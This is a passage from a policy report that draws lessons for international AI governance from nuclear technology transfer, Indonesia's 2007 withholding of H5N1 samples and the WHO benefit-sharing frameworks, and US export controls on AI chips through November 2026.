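Kroenig and three other scholars responded to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010), an exchange in which Fuhrmann also took part. If only sensitive help is dangerous, suppliers can sell reactors and refuse to sell enrichment plants, but if Fuhrmann is right, reactors and training carry some risk too. India fits the narrower view poorly, because it built a bomb but is not among Kroenig's 12 recipients.

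Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examined the IAEA's technical cooperation from 1972 to 2000. They separated projects on the nuclear fuel cycle, such as uranium mining and reactor design, from projects in medicine or farming. Increasing the number of fuel-cycle projects under way in a country from the average of 0.7 to 4.1 raised the predicted chance that it had a weapons programme in a given year from 0.14% to 0.75%. For a country like Iran in 2000, the same increase added 12 percentage points. When they controlled for these projects, aid from individual countries no longer had a significant effect, although their data start too late to include CIRUS or the French help to Israel.

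Countries with weapons programmes took disproportionately many projects on the fuel cycle. Brown and Kaplow considered whether these governments simply liked everything nuclear, but in that case the governments should have taken more projects of every kind. Fuel-cycle projects predicted the start of a weapons programme three years later, though the result was only weakly significant statistically. They did not predict whether an existing programme would continue over the same interval. The influence probably runs both ways, with aid making weapons cheaper and governments that want weapons asking for aid that would help build them.

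The agency's internal checks were also poor. Former safeguards officials told Brown and Kaplow that before 2005 their department reviewed projects only after the fact. One of them marked several projects as risky and discovered that nobody had done so before. A former inspector said all the uranium in Pakistan's weapons programme came from sources that IAEA aid had helped develop.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) examines whether countries that build nuclear power stations go on to seek weapons. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had power reactors in operation or under construction and never pursued weapons. Of the 17 that did pursue them after 1954, only Argentina already had a power reactor running, and scholars doubt that Argentina wanted a bomb. *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (Hymans, 2011) also questions the charge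 against Atoms for Peace, using the case of Tito's Yugoslavia. Miller lists Yugoslavia among the countries that explored nuclear weapons but never pursued them.

Miller's data make it unlikely that nuclear energy programmes greatly increase the chance that a country seeks or acquires nuclear weapons, as is often feared, but there are too few cases to rule out a moderate effect. Countries with a power reactor running or under construction started four weapons programmes in 780 country-years, a rate of 0.51% a year, compared with 0.20% for other countries. After Miller adjusted for wealth and industry, their odds of starting one were 1.4 times as high, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Among countries that did pursue weapons, four of the nine with energy programmes acquired them, as did three of the eight without.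 Reclassifying North Korea would change this to five of ten and two of seven.

| Study | Help or activity studied | Main result | Does CIRUS count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Civilian cooperation agreements | Weapons programmes and weapons more likely | Yes |
| Kroenig | Weapon designs, weapons-grade material, enrichment, reprocessing | Risk of acquiring weapons about eight times as high | No |
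| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA fuel-cycle projects | Yearly chance of having a programme rises from 0.14% to 0.75% | No |
| Miller | Power reactors | Odds of starting a programme 1.4 times as high, not significant | No, but India's power reactors do |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Miller left out research reactors, and he points out that more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Training and research may well help a weapons programme a little, enrichment technology a lot, and a finished power industry almost not at all.

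Miller's explanation for the weak effect of power reactors matters most for importing countries. An energy programme attracts foreign intelligence agencies and inspectors, and it gives a government more to lose from sanctions. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common kind of power reactor, so most of the 31 would have risked their electricity by building a bomb. On this account, dependence on imports helped make the bargain work.

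But Miller also argues that the controls existed because policymakers expected reactors to spread weapons. Because civilian technology spread under growing supervision, the record cannot show what would have happened if suppliers had shared it without conditions.

### What carries over to AI

Wasil and colleagues take two main lessons for AI from the IAEA: inspection is essential to any agreement, and shared benefits give countries a reason to join. The lesson about benefits transfers fairly easily, since importing countries want AI at least as much as they wanted reactors. Whether the lesson about inspection transfers depends on what there is to inspect.

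Model weights are harder to account for than fissile material. Taking eight kilograms of plutonium from a store leaves it eight kilograms short, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, and a single stolen copy can become thousands. No inspector can certify how many copies exist. An agreement on weights alone might end up closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections. Wasil and colleagues note that the Soviet Union secretly violated that convention until defectors exposed the violations.

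Hosted access is more like imported reactor fuel, because the customer continues to need something that the supplier controls. The threat of a cutoff is even stronger than with fuel, since a provider can end hosted access within minutes, while a reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel already inside it. Open-weight models are more like CIRUS, because the recipient can keep using them even if the supplier later objects to the purpose. A supplier that wants lasting influence should therefore prefer hosted access, and many importing governments distrust hosted access because it gives the supplier that influence.

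That influence also depends on the supplier having no rival willing to sell. When the United States stopped supplying fuel for India's Tarapur power station, France took over. Miller cites research suggesting that competition among nuclear suppliers can weaken their export standards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was able to limit this competition partly because the Soviet Union was a member from the start. A comparable group for AI would need to include China, because a buyer who can download a Chinese model that is nearly as good will have less reason to accept American conditions on a hosted one.

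Chips fit the nuclear model better than anything else in AI. They are physical, few companies can make them, and a supplier can attach conditions to each order and refuse the next one. A large data centre is about as hard to hide as a power station. Suppliers could copy the 1978 rule and sell chips only to countries that open all their large data centres to inspection, whoever built them. But chips need no refuelling, so a buyer who breaks the terms can keep running them for years. Refusing to sell more would affect the buyer only gradually, as the old chips wear out or become outdated.

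Inspecting a data centre would also be harder than inspecting a reactor. Uranium enriched to 90% is suspicious whatever its owner says about it, but a chip analysing X-rays looks the same from outside as one removing a model's safeguards. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use, which would help them notice very large training runs. To learn what the chips were computing, they would need access to logs and software that companies and governments regard as secret. The United States rejected a verification method for biological weapons partly because of such concerns about proprietary information. Renting complicates inspection further because the user may be in a different country from the machines.

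Nuclear suppliers could also separate the technology into parts, selling reactors while refusing to sell enrichment plants. CIRUS showed that the separation was imperfect, but importing countries still got something valuable. AI can't be divided as cleanly, because the same model can serve defenders and attackers. A provider of hosted access can make a rougher separation by refusing some requests and approving some customers.

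The biggest difference from the NPT is that most low- and middle-income countries have no prospect of building a frontier model, so their promise not to build one is worth little. When countries such as Sweden and Japan joined the NPT, they gave up weapons they could probably have built. Low- and middle-income countries could offer other useful commitments, such as stopping the resale of chips, investigating misuse or reporting incidents, but these would not restrain the most dangerous development, which happens in the supplier countries. Inspecting only the importing countries' data centres would miss most of the world's AI computing power. The NPT has a similar imbalance, since the five recognised nuclear powers promised only to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline.

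An AI bargain would also have to adapt faster than the nuclear one did. The Nuclear Suppliers Group took until 1992 to close a gap that India had exposed in 1974. AI capabilities that only one company has today may be freely available within a year or two, so an AI bargain that took 18 years to adjust would usually cover old models.

Importing countries also have reason for caution, because a supplier can break its side of the deal. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was initially still complying. Iran then reduced its compliance in stages. A country that opened its data centres to inspectors in exchange for AI would run the same risk, and it could not take back what the inspectors had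 already learned.

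## Indonesia's flu samples and the bargain over pandemic vaccines

Suppliers held most of the leverage in the nuclear bargain because they could refuse to sell. In a 2007 dispute over influenza, Indonesia, an importer, had leverage because it could refuse to share virus samples. It relied on foreign companies for vaccines against H5N1, a bird flu virus that sometimes infects people and often kills them. But vaccine makers needed recent samples of the virus, and by mid-2007 Indonesia had reported more human cases than any other country. Indonesia withheld its samples, so scientists elsewhere knew less about a virus that might have started a pandemic. The negotiations that followed gave poorer countries a claim on future pandemic vaccines.

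### How the dispute began

For about 50 years, countries had sent influenza samples free of charge to a network of laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO). The laboratories tracked how the viruses were changing and prepared strains for companies to turn into vaccines. Indonesia found its first human cases of H5N1 in July 2005 and sent specimens to network laboratories in the United States and Hong Kong.

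Indonesian officials later explained in a medical journal why they stopped sharing H5N1 samples. *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (CIDRAP, 2008), a summary by the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service, reports that foreign scientists began presenting analyses of Indonesian viruses in April 2006 without asking or notifying Indonesia. WHO guidance had said that its laboratories would seek permission before publishing results or passing samples outside the network. In late 2006, a journalist confirmed to officials that an Australian company planned to make a vaccine from a virus Indonesia had supplied. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) reports that WHO also acknowledged that applicants had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without the supplying countries' consent.

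Indonesia sent no samples after the end of 2006. In March 2007 its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, demanded a "legally binding" guarantee that nobody would use its samples to develop vaccines the country could not afford (CIDRAP, *Indonesia wants legal pact on sharing H5N1 samples*, 2007). Her government also arranged to give samples directly to one company in return for vaccine technology, according to an account on the campaign site Our World Is Not for Sale. China, Thailand and Vietnam had earlier delayed sharing viruses for similar reasons.

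The United States and Japan promised $18 million to help six countries, including Indonesia, build vaccine factories and a stockpile. WHO considered a stockpile of up to 60 million doses for developing countries, the trade publication WATTAgNet reported. In May 2007 Supari announced that Indonesia had resumed sharing samples by sending them to a laboratory in Tokyo. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, then asked WHO to draw up fairer terms. But in August a senior WHO official, David Heymann, complained that Indonesia was still withholding viruses and "putting the public health security of the whole world at risk", CIDRAP reported. Indonesia resumed some sharing in September.

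Neither side had a decisive legal argument. Indonesia relied on the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that recognises countries' rights over their own biological resources. Fidler objects that the treaty protects resources people have cultivated or conserved, whereas Indonesia had done neither with H5N1 and wanted to be rid of it. The United States argued that WHO's International Health Regulations obliged countries to share viruses without preconditions. But the regulations, which took effect only in June 2007, refer to "public health information", and Indonesia replied that a virus is not information. Indonesia still won the point of principle, because the 2007 resolution and both later agreements recognise states' sovereign right over their biological resources.

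### What the withholding risked

Scientists use fresh samples to check whether a virus is adapting to people and whether drugs and tests for it still work. Losing access to H5N1 samples from Indonesia was particularly bad because the country had recorded 116 human cases by the end of 2007, about a quarter of them in clusters of blood relatives. In the largest cluster, in May 2006, seven of eight infected relatives died, and people feared that a pandemic was beginning.

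H5N1 did not cause a pandemic, so withholding the samples led to no known disaster. The negotiators were lucky, since nobody in 2007 could have known how the virus would change. Indonesia would also have been among the first to suffer if the virus had begun to spread easily between people, so its threat to keep withholding samples was dangerous for Indonesia as well.

The talks took four more years. They stalled at the 2009 Assembly over whether the contracts for sharing samples should guarantee benefits and settle who could patent the resulting products. *Attitudes towards transfers of human tissue samples across borders* reports that developing countries wanted both in the contracts, which developed countries opposed. That year a different influenza virus, H1N1, did cause a pandemic. The virologist Malik Peiris recalls in the interview *One world, one health* that laboratories had the virus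 within days and that WHO sent vaccines to developing countries, though not enough for everybody. Peter Horby, interviewed with him, thinks Indonesia's refusal did some good because it forced people to consider how to share the benefits of research.

### What laboratories and manufacturers promise

In May 2011 the Assembly adopted a weaker form of the rules Indonesia had demanded. Under WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework* (2011), countries should quickly send samples from every human case of an influenza virus with pandemic potential, "as feasible". By sending samples, they consent to WHO's laboratories passing the material on under standard contracts. The laboratories accept fixed terms of reference, and a tracking system records where each sample goes. The framework is only a recommendation to governments, so any legal force it has comes from the contracts.

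A company that wants samples signs a contract with WHO. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two of six commitments:

- donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine production to WHO as the doses are made
- reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices
- donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral drugs
- reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms
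- license it without royalties

WHO can negotiate the two vaccine percentages within a range of 5% to 20%. Disputes that the parties cannot settle go to binding arbitration. A company can meet its obligations without promising any vaccine, for example by donating antivirals and licensing a patent.

Companies that use the laboratory network also pay WHO a combined $28 million a year. By the framework's fifteenth anniversary in 2026, these payments had reached $350 million, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, and the programme had supported 86 countries. WHO had signed more than 100 contracts with recipients of samples. These contracts secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to five million courses of antivirals and 250,000 diagnostic kits.

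Eleven percent is a large improvement on having no guaranteed supply, but low- and middle-income countries have more than four-fifths of the world's people. Some, such as India and China, make their own vaccines, but the others would still have to compete for most of their doses. The yearly payments of $28 million, divided equally among 86 countries, come to about $326,000 each, enough to train staff and equip a laboratory but not to build a vaccine industry. Indonesia gets no priority for forcing countries to negotiate, because WHO is meant to distribute the benefits according to public health risk and need.

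Nobody has yet had to deliver the promised doses, because no influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011 and the framework did not apply to COVID-19, which is caused by a coronavirus. The promise would be hardest to keep early in a pandemic, when a government with a vaccine factory in its territory might forbid exports until its own population was safe. Binding arbitration would be little help then, since it could easily take longer than the first wave of infections. The payments are more reliable than the doses, because companies make them every year and countries can use the money before a pandemic starts.

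### The same trade in the Pandemic Agreement

After COVID-19, developing countries sought similar terms for other dangerous pathogens. WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 without the United States, which had announced it was leaving the organisation. Article 12 sets a target of giving WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests each participating manufacturer makes during a pandemic emergency ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). Manufacturers must donate at least 10% of their production and reserve the rest of WHO's share at affordable prices, "with flexibility" according to their nature and capacity.

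If a factory made 100 million doses in a month, WHO would therefore receive at least 10 million free and could expect to buy up to 10 million more. Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports developing countries' positions, complains that only the donated half is guaranteed. But the donation would be compulsory for participating companies, whereas vaccine makers under the influenza framework can choose other commitments instead.

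| | Influenza framework (2011) | Pandemic Agreement (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | Influenza viruses with human pandemic potential | Pathogens with pandemic potential; exact definition still in dispute |
| Vaccine supply | Optional; usually 10% donated or reserved, within a range of 5–20% | Target of 20%, with at least 10% donated |
| Yearly payments | $28 million in total | Amount still to be agreed |
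| Status in November 2026 | In operation, but no influenza pandemic since adoption | Not yet open for signature |

CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reported that the agreement cannot open for signature until members adopt an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. It then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. Negotiators missed their original May 2026 target for the annex. Their ninth meeting ended without a final text on 13 November 2026, though they said they had made significant progress. They plan further rounds in January, February and March and hope to finish by May 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026).

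The main dispute is over when companies must commit. African countries want manufacturers to sign binding contracts with WHO before seeing any data on a pathogen. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the European Union opposes such standard contracts and calls the demand "transactional". Indonesia, now speaking for a group of developing countries, replied in September that there is "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to".

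Genetic sequences make this harder to settle than the 2007 dispute. The influenza contracts cover physical material, but laboratories can copy a sequence and send it anywhere, and companies designed COVID-19 vaccines from a published one. Developed countries want users to have anonymous access to sequences, according to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. With anonymous access, WHO would be unable to tell which companies owed it anything. A country that publishes a sequence openly gives up most of the bargaining power that Indonesia had with its samples.

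Some governments are therefore making their cooperation conditional again. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that one developing-country delegate said their side could not accept a duty to share pathogens and sequences without contracts and early benefits. Many countries also now require a company to negotiate terms with the government before using a virus from its territory commercially. *Pandemic Influenza Vaccines* warns that this may slow sharing, which took only days in 2009. A working annex would reduce this risk by replacing many separate negotiations with one set of terms.

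### What importing countries could withhold from AI suppliers

Indonesia's flu samples gave it leverage because vaccine makers needed them and could not get the same viruses elsewhere. Countries that import AI have several things that suppliers want, but few are as hard to replace.

| What a country holds | Why suppliers want it | How easily they can replace it | What withholding it would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
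| Market | Users and revenue | Easily for a small country, much less so for India | Local users lose the service or switch |
| Minerals | Chips and electrical equipment | With difficulty where one country dominates supply, until new mines open | Export income |
| Energy and land | Sites for data centres | Easily before construction, with difficulty afterwards | Investment and jobs |
| Data | Better products in local languages and fields such as health | Not needed again once copied | Worse models for local people |
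| Votes | Wide acceptance of international rules | Easily for one vote, less so for a bloc | Delay to rules that might reduce risk |
| Incident reports | Evidence of new attacks and failures | With difficulty if the developer cannot see the use | Other countries stay exposed |

Market access is probably the strongest of these for a large country. An American company that loses the Indian market may lose it to a Chinese one, so competition between suppliers would strengthen the buyer's position, as in the nuclear trade. But a low-income country with few paying users can't threaten much by itself, and a boycott would hurt its own hospitals and businesses before it hurt the supplier.

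Minerals are physical, like virus samples, so a government can stop them at the border. But only a few countries have enough of any one mineral for an export ban to matter, and buyers can draw on stocks while they look for other sources. Energy and land give a government more leverage after a data centre is built than before. Before construction, the company can make potential host countries compete for the project. Afterwards, it cannot move its expensive buildings, but it may already have secured its power supply in an exclusive contract.

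Data, like genetic sequences, gives a country little leverage once shared. A ministry that has handed over its health records can no longer threaten to withhold them, although it can still charge for new ones. Votes give a country leverage only if suppliers want an agreement that needs wide support, as some do in United Nations talks on AI.

In AI, incident reports are the closest equivalent to Indonesia's flu samples. A new kind of attack may appear first in a country that did nothing to cause it, and evidence from there could help everyone else prepare. How much a supplier needs that evidence depends on how the attackers access the model. After the attack on Mexican agencies, Anthropic could examine the hackers' requests itself, though Mexico knew more about the damage. If attackers use an open-weight model, the victim's records may be the only evidence.

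Most low-income countries lack the response teams to collect such evidence, let alone bargain with it. *Understanding the expectations, positions and ambitions of LMICs during pandemic treaty negotiations* finds that Brazil's own research and drug production strengthen its bargaining position, and that laws on benefit sharing do not ensure a fair deal by themselves. The most useful precedent for AI may therefore be the influenza framework's yearly payments. Suppliers could pay for response teams in importing countries, and those countries could promise to report serious incidents promptly. Both sides would need to settle the terms beforehand, because a government that withheld evidence of a spreading attack to get a better deal would repeat the most dangerous part of Indonesia's strategy. Malware can cross borders within hours, which leaves far less time for negotiation than H5N1 did.

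## American rules for exporting AI chips, from caps to promotion

Chips are the easiest part of AI to attach conditions to, and the United States has changed its conditions twice since January 2025. It first announced a cap on how many advanced chips most countries could buy, then dropped the cap before it took effect and began promoting exports. In November 2026 it added licence requirements for a few countries it suspects of letting chips reach China.

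### The caps of January 2025

In the Biden administration's last week in office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports for the US Commerce Department, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025), the Framework required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions.

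The exceptions depended mainly on where the buyer was. Eighteen allies, including Japan, France and Canada, could buy with few limits, while adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could buy nothing. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts about 120 other countries, whose purchases were capped. None of the 18 allies was a low- or middle-income country, so all such countries faced a cap or a ban. The caps also applied to richer partners such as Poland, Israel and Singapore.

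The Framework measured chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Each capped country could import 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The bureau would normally approve licences below the cap and refuse them above it. The White House said it could double the cap for a government that aligned its export controls and technology security with those of the United States.

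Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per buyer a year, needed no licence and did not count towards the national cap.

Large companies could apply for a general approval to build data centres abroad. A company based in the United States or an allied country had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in those countries, and could place no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. A company based in a capped country could seek approval for a particular location, with a ceiling of about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

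The Framework also controlled model weights for the first time. It covered the closed (unpublished) weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Companies generally needed a licence to move these weights to a capped country, but people there could still use the models over the network.

The cap was high enough for a country to train a model that crossed the weights threshold of 10^26 operations. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed for training performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 50,000 of them in one data centre would reach the threshold in about two months. The 1,700 allowed under the small-order exemption would need almost five years, so the exemption was safe by the Framework's own standard.

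### What Kenya could have bought

Kenya is a useful mid-sized example because its government wanted a large data centre. The figures below assume that an H100 costs $30,000 and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. They also assume ten Kenyan organisations order the small-buyer maximum every year, and one American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s worldwide places the full 7% in Kenya.

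| Route | H100s by the end of 2027 | Cost of chips | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed purchases under the national cap | 50,000 | $1.5 billion | 70 MW |
| Ten small buyers, 1,700 chips a year each | 51,000 | $1.5 billion | 71 MW |
| One approved American cloud company | 70,000 | $2.1 billion | 98 MW |
| Total | 171,000 | $5.1 billion | 239 MW |

The total would use about a tenth of Kenya's peak electricity demand, which reached a record 2,444 megawatts in January (Thubron, *Microsoft's $1 billion Kenya AI data center*). Even a single small buyer would have to spend $51 million a year on chips. Kenya would have run out of money and electricity long before it reached the cap, as would nearly every low-income country. The cap mattered for the few importing countries where companies were already planning very large data centres, such as Malaysia and India.

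The Framework's larger effect on Kenya was on who could own the chips. An American company with general approval could install chips there without counting against the national cap, and the largest of these companies could have placed more chips in Kenya than the cap allowed everyone else combined. A Kenyan company had to get a licence under the cap or go through its own approval process for anything larger than a small order. The easiest way for Kenya to get more computing power was therefore to host machines that an American company owned and could monitor and switch off.

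### Why the drafters wanted caps, and why they fell

The Framework argued that advanced AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and run mass surveillance. It aimed to keep the largest training runs and the weights of the most capable models in places with strong security, while ordinary use spread elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the aim as "secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI".

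Chip makers and cloud companies replied that buyers who could not get enough American chips would turn to Chinese ones and then stay with them. In the short run, few buyers could have switched, because Huawei makes so few AI chips. The argument was stronger over the cap's three years, because a government planning a large data centre chooses a supplier well before it needs the chips. Buyers could also turn to Chinese models, since limits on American chips would not have blocked access to them.

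The complaint that the Framework ranked partners was harder to answer. The Framework divided the European Union, treating Germany as an ally and capping Poland, and implied that the United States trusted India less than it trusted Ireland. A cap on a country like Bolivia would have offended its government without preventing anything, since Bolivia was not going to buy 50,000 chips.

American industry and partner governments protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Framework. Companies would have had to start complying on 15 May, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Because the caps were never enforced, nobody can say whether they would have reduced diversion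 or sent customers to China. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and during that time companies were unsure which parts still applied.

### A catalogue of American AI

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which directed the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete packages of American AI. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* lists reducing other countries' dependence on AI from "foreign adversaries" as one aim. An importing country that switched to these packages would depend on American suppliers instead.

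According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, companies apply to the program in groups, and each group must offer hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. If at least 51% of the hardware's value is American, Commerce presumes the package meets its test for American content. Foreign companies may join unless they are based in China or under Chinese ownership or control. Applicants must name a target country or region and describe the foreign competition there. Commerce favours markets where American support could persuade a buyer not to choose a Chinese supplier, so a poor country that Chinese companies ignore may get little attention.

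The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported that Commerce had received 78 applications by the summer of 2026. In November, Commerce selected 33 groups led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM (Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* lists several more). The programme is now called the American SI Exports Program because the administration has started calling AI "Super Intelligence".

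American diplomats will offer foreign governments and companies a "menu" of these packages (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Sellers get introductions to foreign officials, faster reviews of their export licences and priority referrals for federal financing, but they do not get a contract. So far, Commerce has approved a list of sellers, and buyers have yet to choose anything. Salesforce's package runs on the company's own cloud platform, so a ministry that bought it would have hosted access.

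A second route opened on 30 November for companies without a full package that want support for a single deal. This may suit poorer countries better, since a health ministry that wants one diagnostic tool does not need five layers of technology.

*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, June 2026) warned that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. The selection criteria give this worry some support, because they cover the package's security and its value to American policy but do not reward a seller for reaching a country that would otherwise go without.

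### Licences for five countries

The government formally withdrew most of the Framework on 19 November 2026, three days after naming the 33 groups, and replaced it with narrower controls. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Brazil and Singapore, all of which except Singapore are low- or middle-income countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these countries. Exports to most other countries outside the older control lists, including Kenya, have no cap and usually need no licence.

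The five countries' own companies bear most of the burden. Chips going to companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, so Amazon can equip a data centre in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian competitor can. Like the Framework, this steers computing power towards owners that Washington can supervise. Brazil also finds it harder to build a domestic fallback that might protect it if an American company withdrew.

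The other main control applies worldwide and covers renting chips. A Chinese company that could not buy chips could still rent them in a third country, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says the rule was meant to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

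This control can also cover chips already abroad. If a data centre in Johor starts renting large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company, it needs American permission even if it bought its chips years earlier, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. If the owner ignores this requirement, the United States can refuse to sell it more chips. Commerce has also said it could restrict exports to the United States from countries whose governments tolerate evasion, so a dispute about chips could affect their other industries.

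Changes in the rules may matter as much as the rules themselves to a government planning a data centre. Brazil faced a cap in January 2025, no cap from May and a licence requirement by November 2026. The Commerce Department can add more countries at any time. A data centre takes years to plan and build, so no importing country can assume that today's terms will still apply when its data centre opens.

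### The Gulf bargain and the Kenyan data centre

The clearest example of chips in exchange for conditions is the United Arab Emirates, a high-income country with money and energy that few importing countries can match. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 had first agreed to reduce its Chinese-linked holdings and remove Chinese equipment from its systems, according to NDTV's *Microsoft's $1 Billion Kenya Data Centre Project Halts Over Payment*. The Biden administration helped arrange the deal, partly to counter Chinese digital projects in Africa (Bénin Web TV's *Kenya : le méga Data Center de Microsoft et G42* (2026)). Microsoft's president joined G42's board, and the companies gave both governments security assurances, which outsiders know mainly from the companies' own summaries.

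G42 got capital and access to Microsoft's cloud service, and chips followed in stages. Microsoft reported in November 2025 that the Biden administration's licences had let it bring the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, into the Emirates, and that the Trump administration had approved another 60,400 that September. By the Framework's measure, the two amounts total about 26,000 H100s, roughly half of what it would have allowed the whole country. G42 had to act before it received anything, and Washington could stop issuing licences if it was dissatisfied. This put Washington in a stronger position as a supplier than Canada had with India once the CIRUS reactor was running.

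Later Gulf deals are much larger. On 23 November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) set out plans to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 would go to QAI, a national company, and the rest to American-operated data centres in Qatar. The deal sets requirements for physical security, remote access and customer checks. Qatar has about three million people, and the planned maximum is six times what the Framework would have allowed India under its national cap.

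Microsoft and G42 also planned a $1 billion data centre in Kenya, announced during President William Ruto's visit to Washington in May 2024. G42 would build it beside the geothermal fields at Olkaria, and Microsoft would use it to sell cloud services across East Africa. The first phase would need 100 megawatts of power, and a later expansion would need up to 1,000.

Nobody has started building the Kenyan data center. Microsoft and G42 wanted the Kenyan government to guarantee a yearly payment for a fixed amount of computing capacity. The two sides discussed partial guarantees and a special account funded from the government's spending on cloud services, but could not agree. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) adds that the Treasury never approved the funding proposal from Kenya's technology ministry.

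Ruto blamed a lack of electricity, saying that running this one data centre would mean cutting off half of Kenya, Semafor reports. This is roughly right for the full project, which would take 41% of peak demand, but not for the first phase, which would take 4%. The unpaid guarantee therefore better explains why even the first phase has not begun. A senior Kenyan official said in May 2026 that the project had "not failed or withdrawn". By August, Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) was calling it suspended, and in September the headline of Whitehead's *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (2026) described it as Microsoft's "most stalled African project".

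None of these accounts of the failure mentions American chip controls. The Emirates and Qatar could pay, so their negotiations focused on security and their ties to China. Kenya's negotiations never reached those issues. Permission to buy chips is worth little to a government that cannot afford them, so a supplier that wants to trade chips for safety commitments with low-income countries would probably have to pay for part of the data centre first.

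### Which conditions reduce catastrophic risk

Washington attaches several kinds of condition to chips, and they do different work.

| Condition | Where it applies | Danger it could reduce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National cap | Framework, never enforced | Very large training runs outside close supervision | Still allowed 10^26 operations in two months |
| Licence to move closed weights | Framework, never enforced | Theft of a dangerous model | Did not cover published models |
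| Physical and remote-access security | Qatar and earlier Gulf deals | Theft of weights; intruders using the chips | Outsiders cannot check it |
| Customer checks | Gulf deals; November 2026 rule | Dangerous users renting chips | The new rule's checks concern ownership |
| Giving up Chinese equipment | G42 | Some risk of spying or diversion | Also removes a commercial rival |
| American content | Export programme | None directly | Concerns market share |

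The security of model weights probably matters most. A stolen model that can help design a pathogen is about as dangerous whether thieves copied it in Virginia or Doha. As more companies run frontier models in foreign data centres, they will store weights in more places. Yet the November rule removed the Framework's control on weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The government can still restrict an individual model, as it did with Fable 5, but protecting weights abroad now depends much more on each company's practices and the terms of individual deals.

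Customer checks could prevent misuse if data centres found out what their customers were doing, but the November rule mainly requires exporters to find out who owns those customers. A data centre must say whether people or companies from China or the other listed countries own or control any of its customers. If it will not answer, the exporter must assume that they do. A criminal group or a careless laboratory with no such connections would pass the check. The rule makes it harder for Chinese developers to train frontier models on rented chips. Whether that lowers catastrophic risk depends on whether the benefit of one fewer competitor near the frontier outweighs the harm from added hostility between the two main suppliers.

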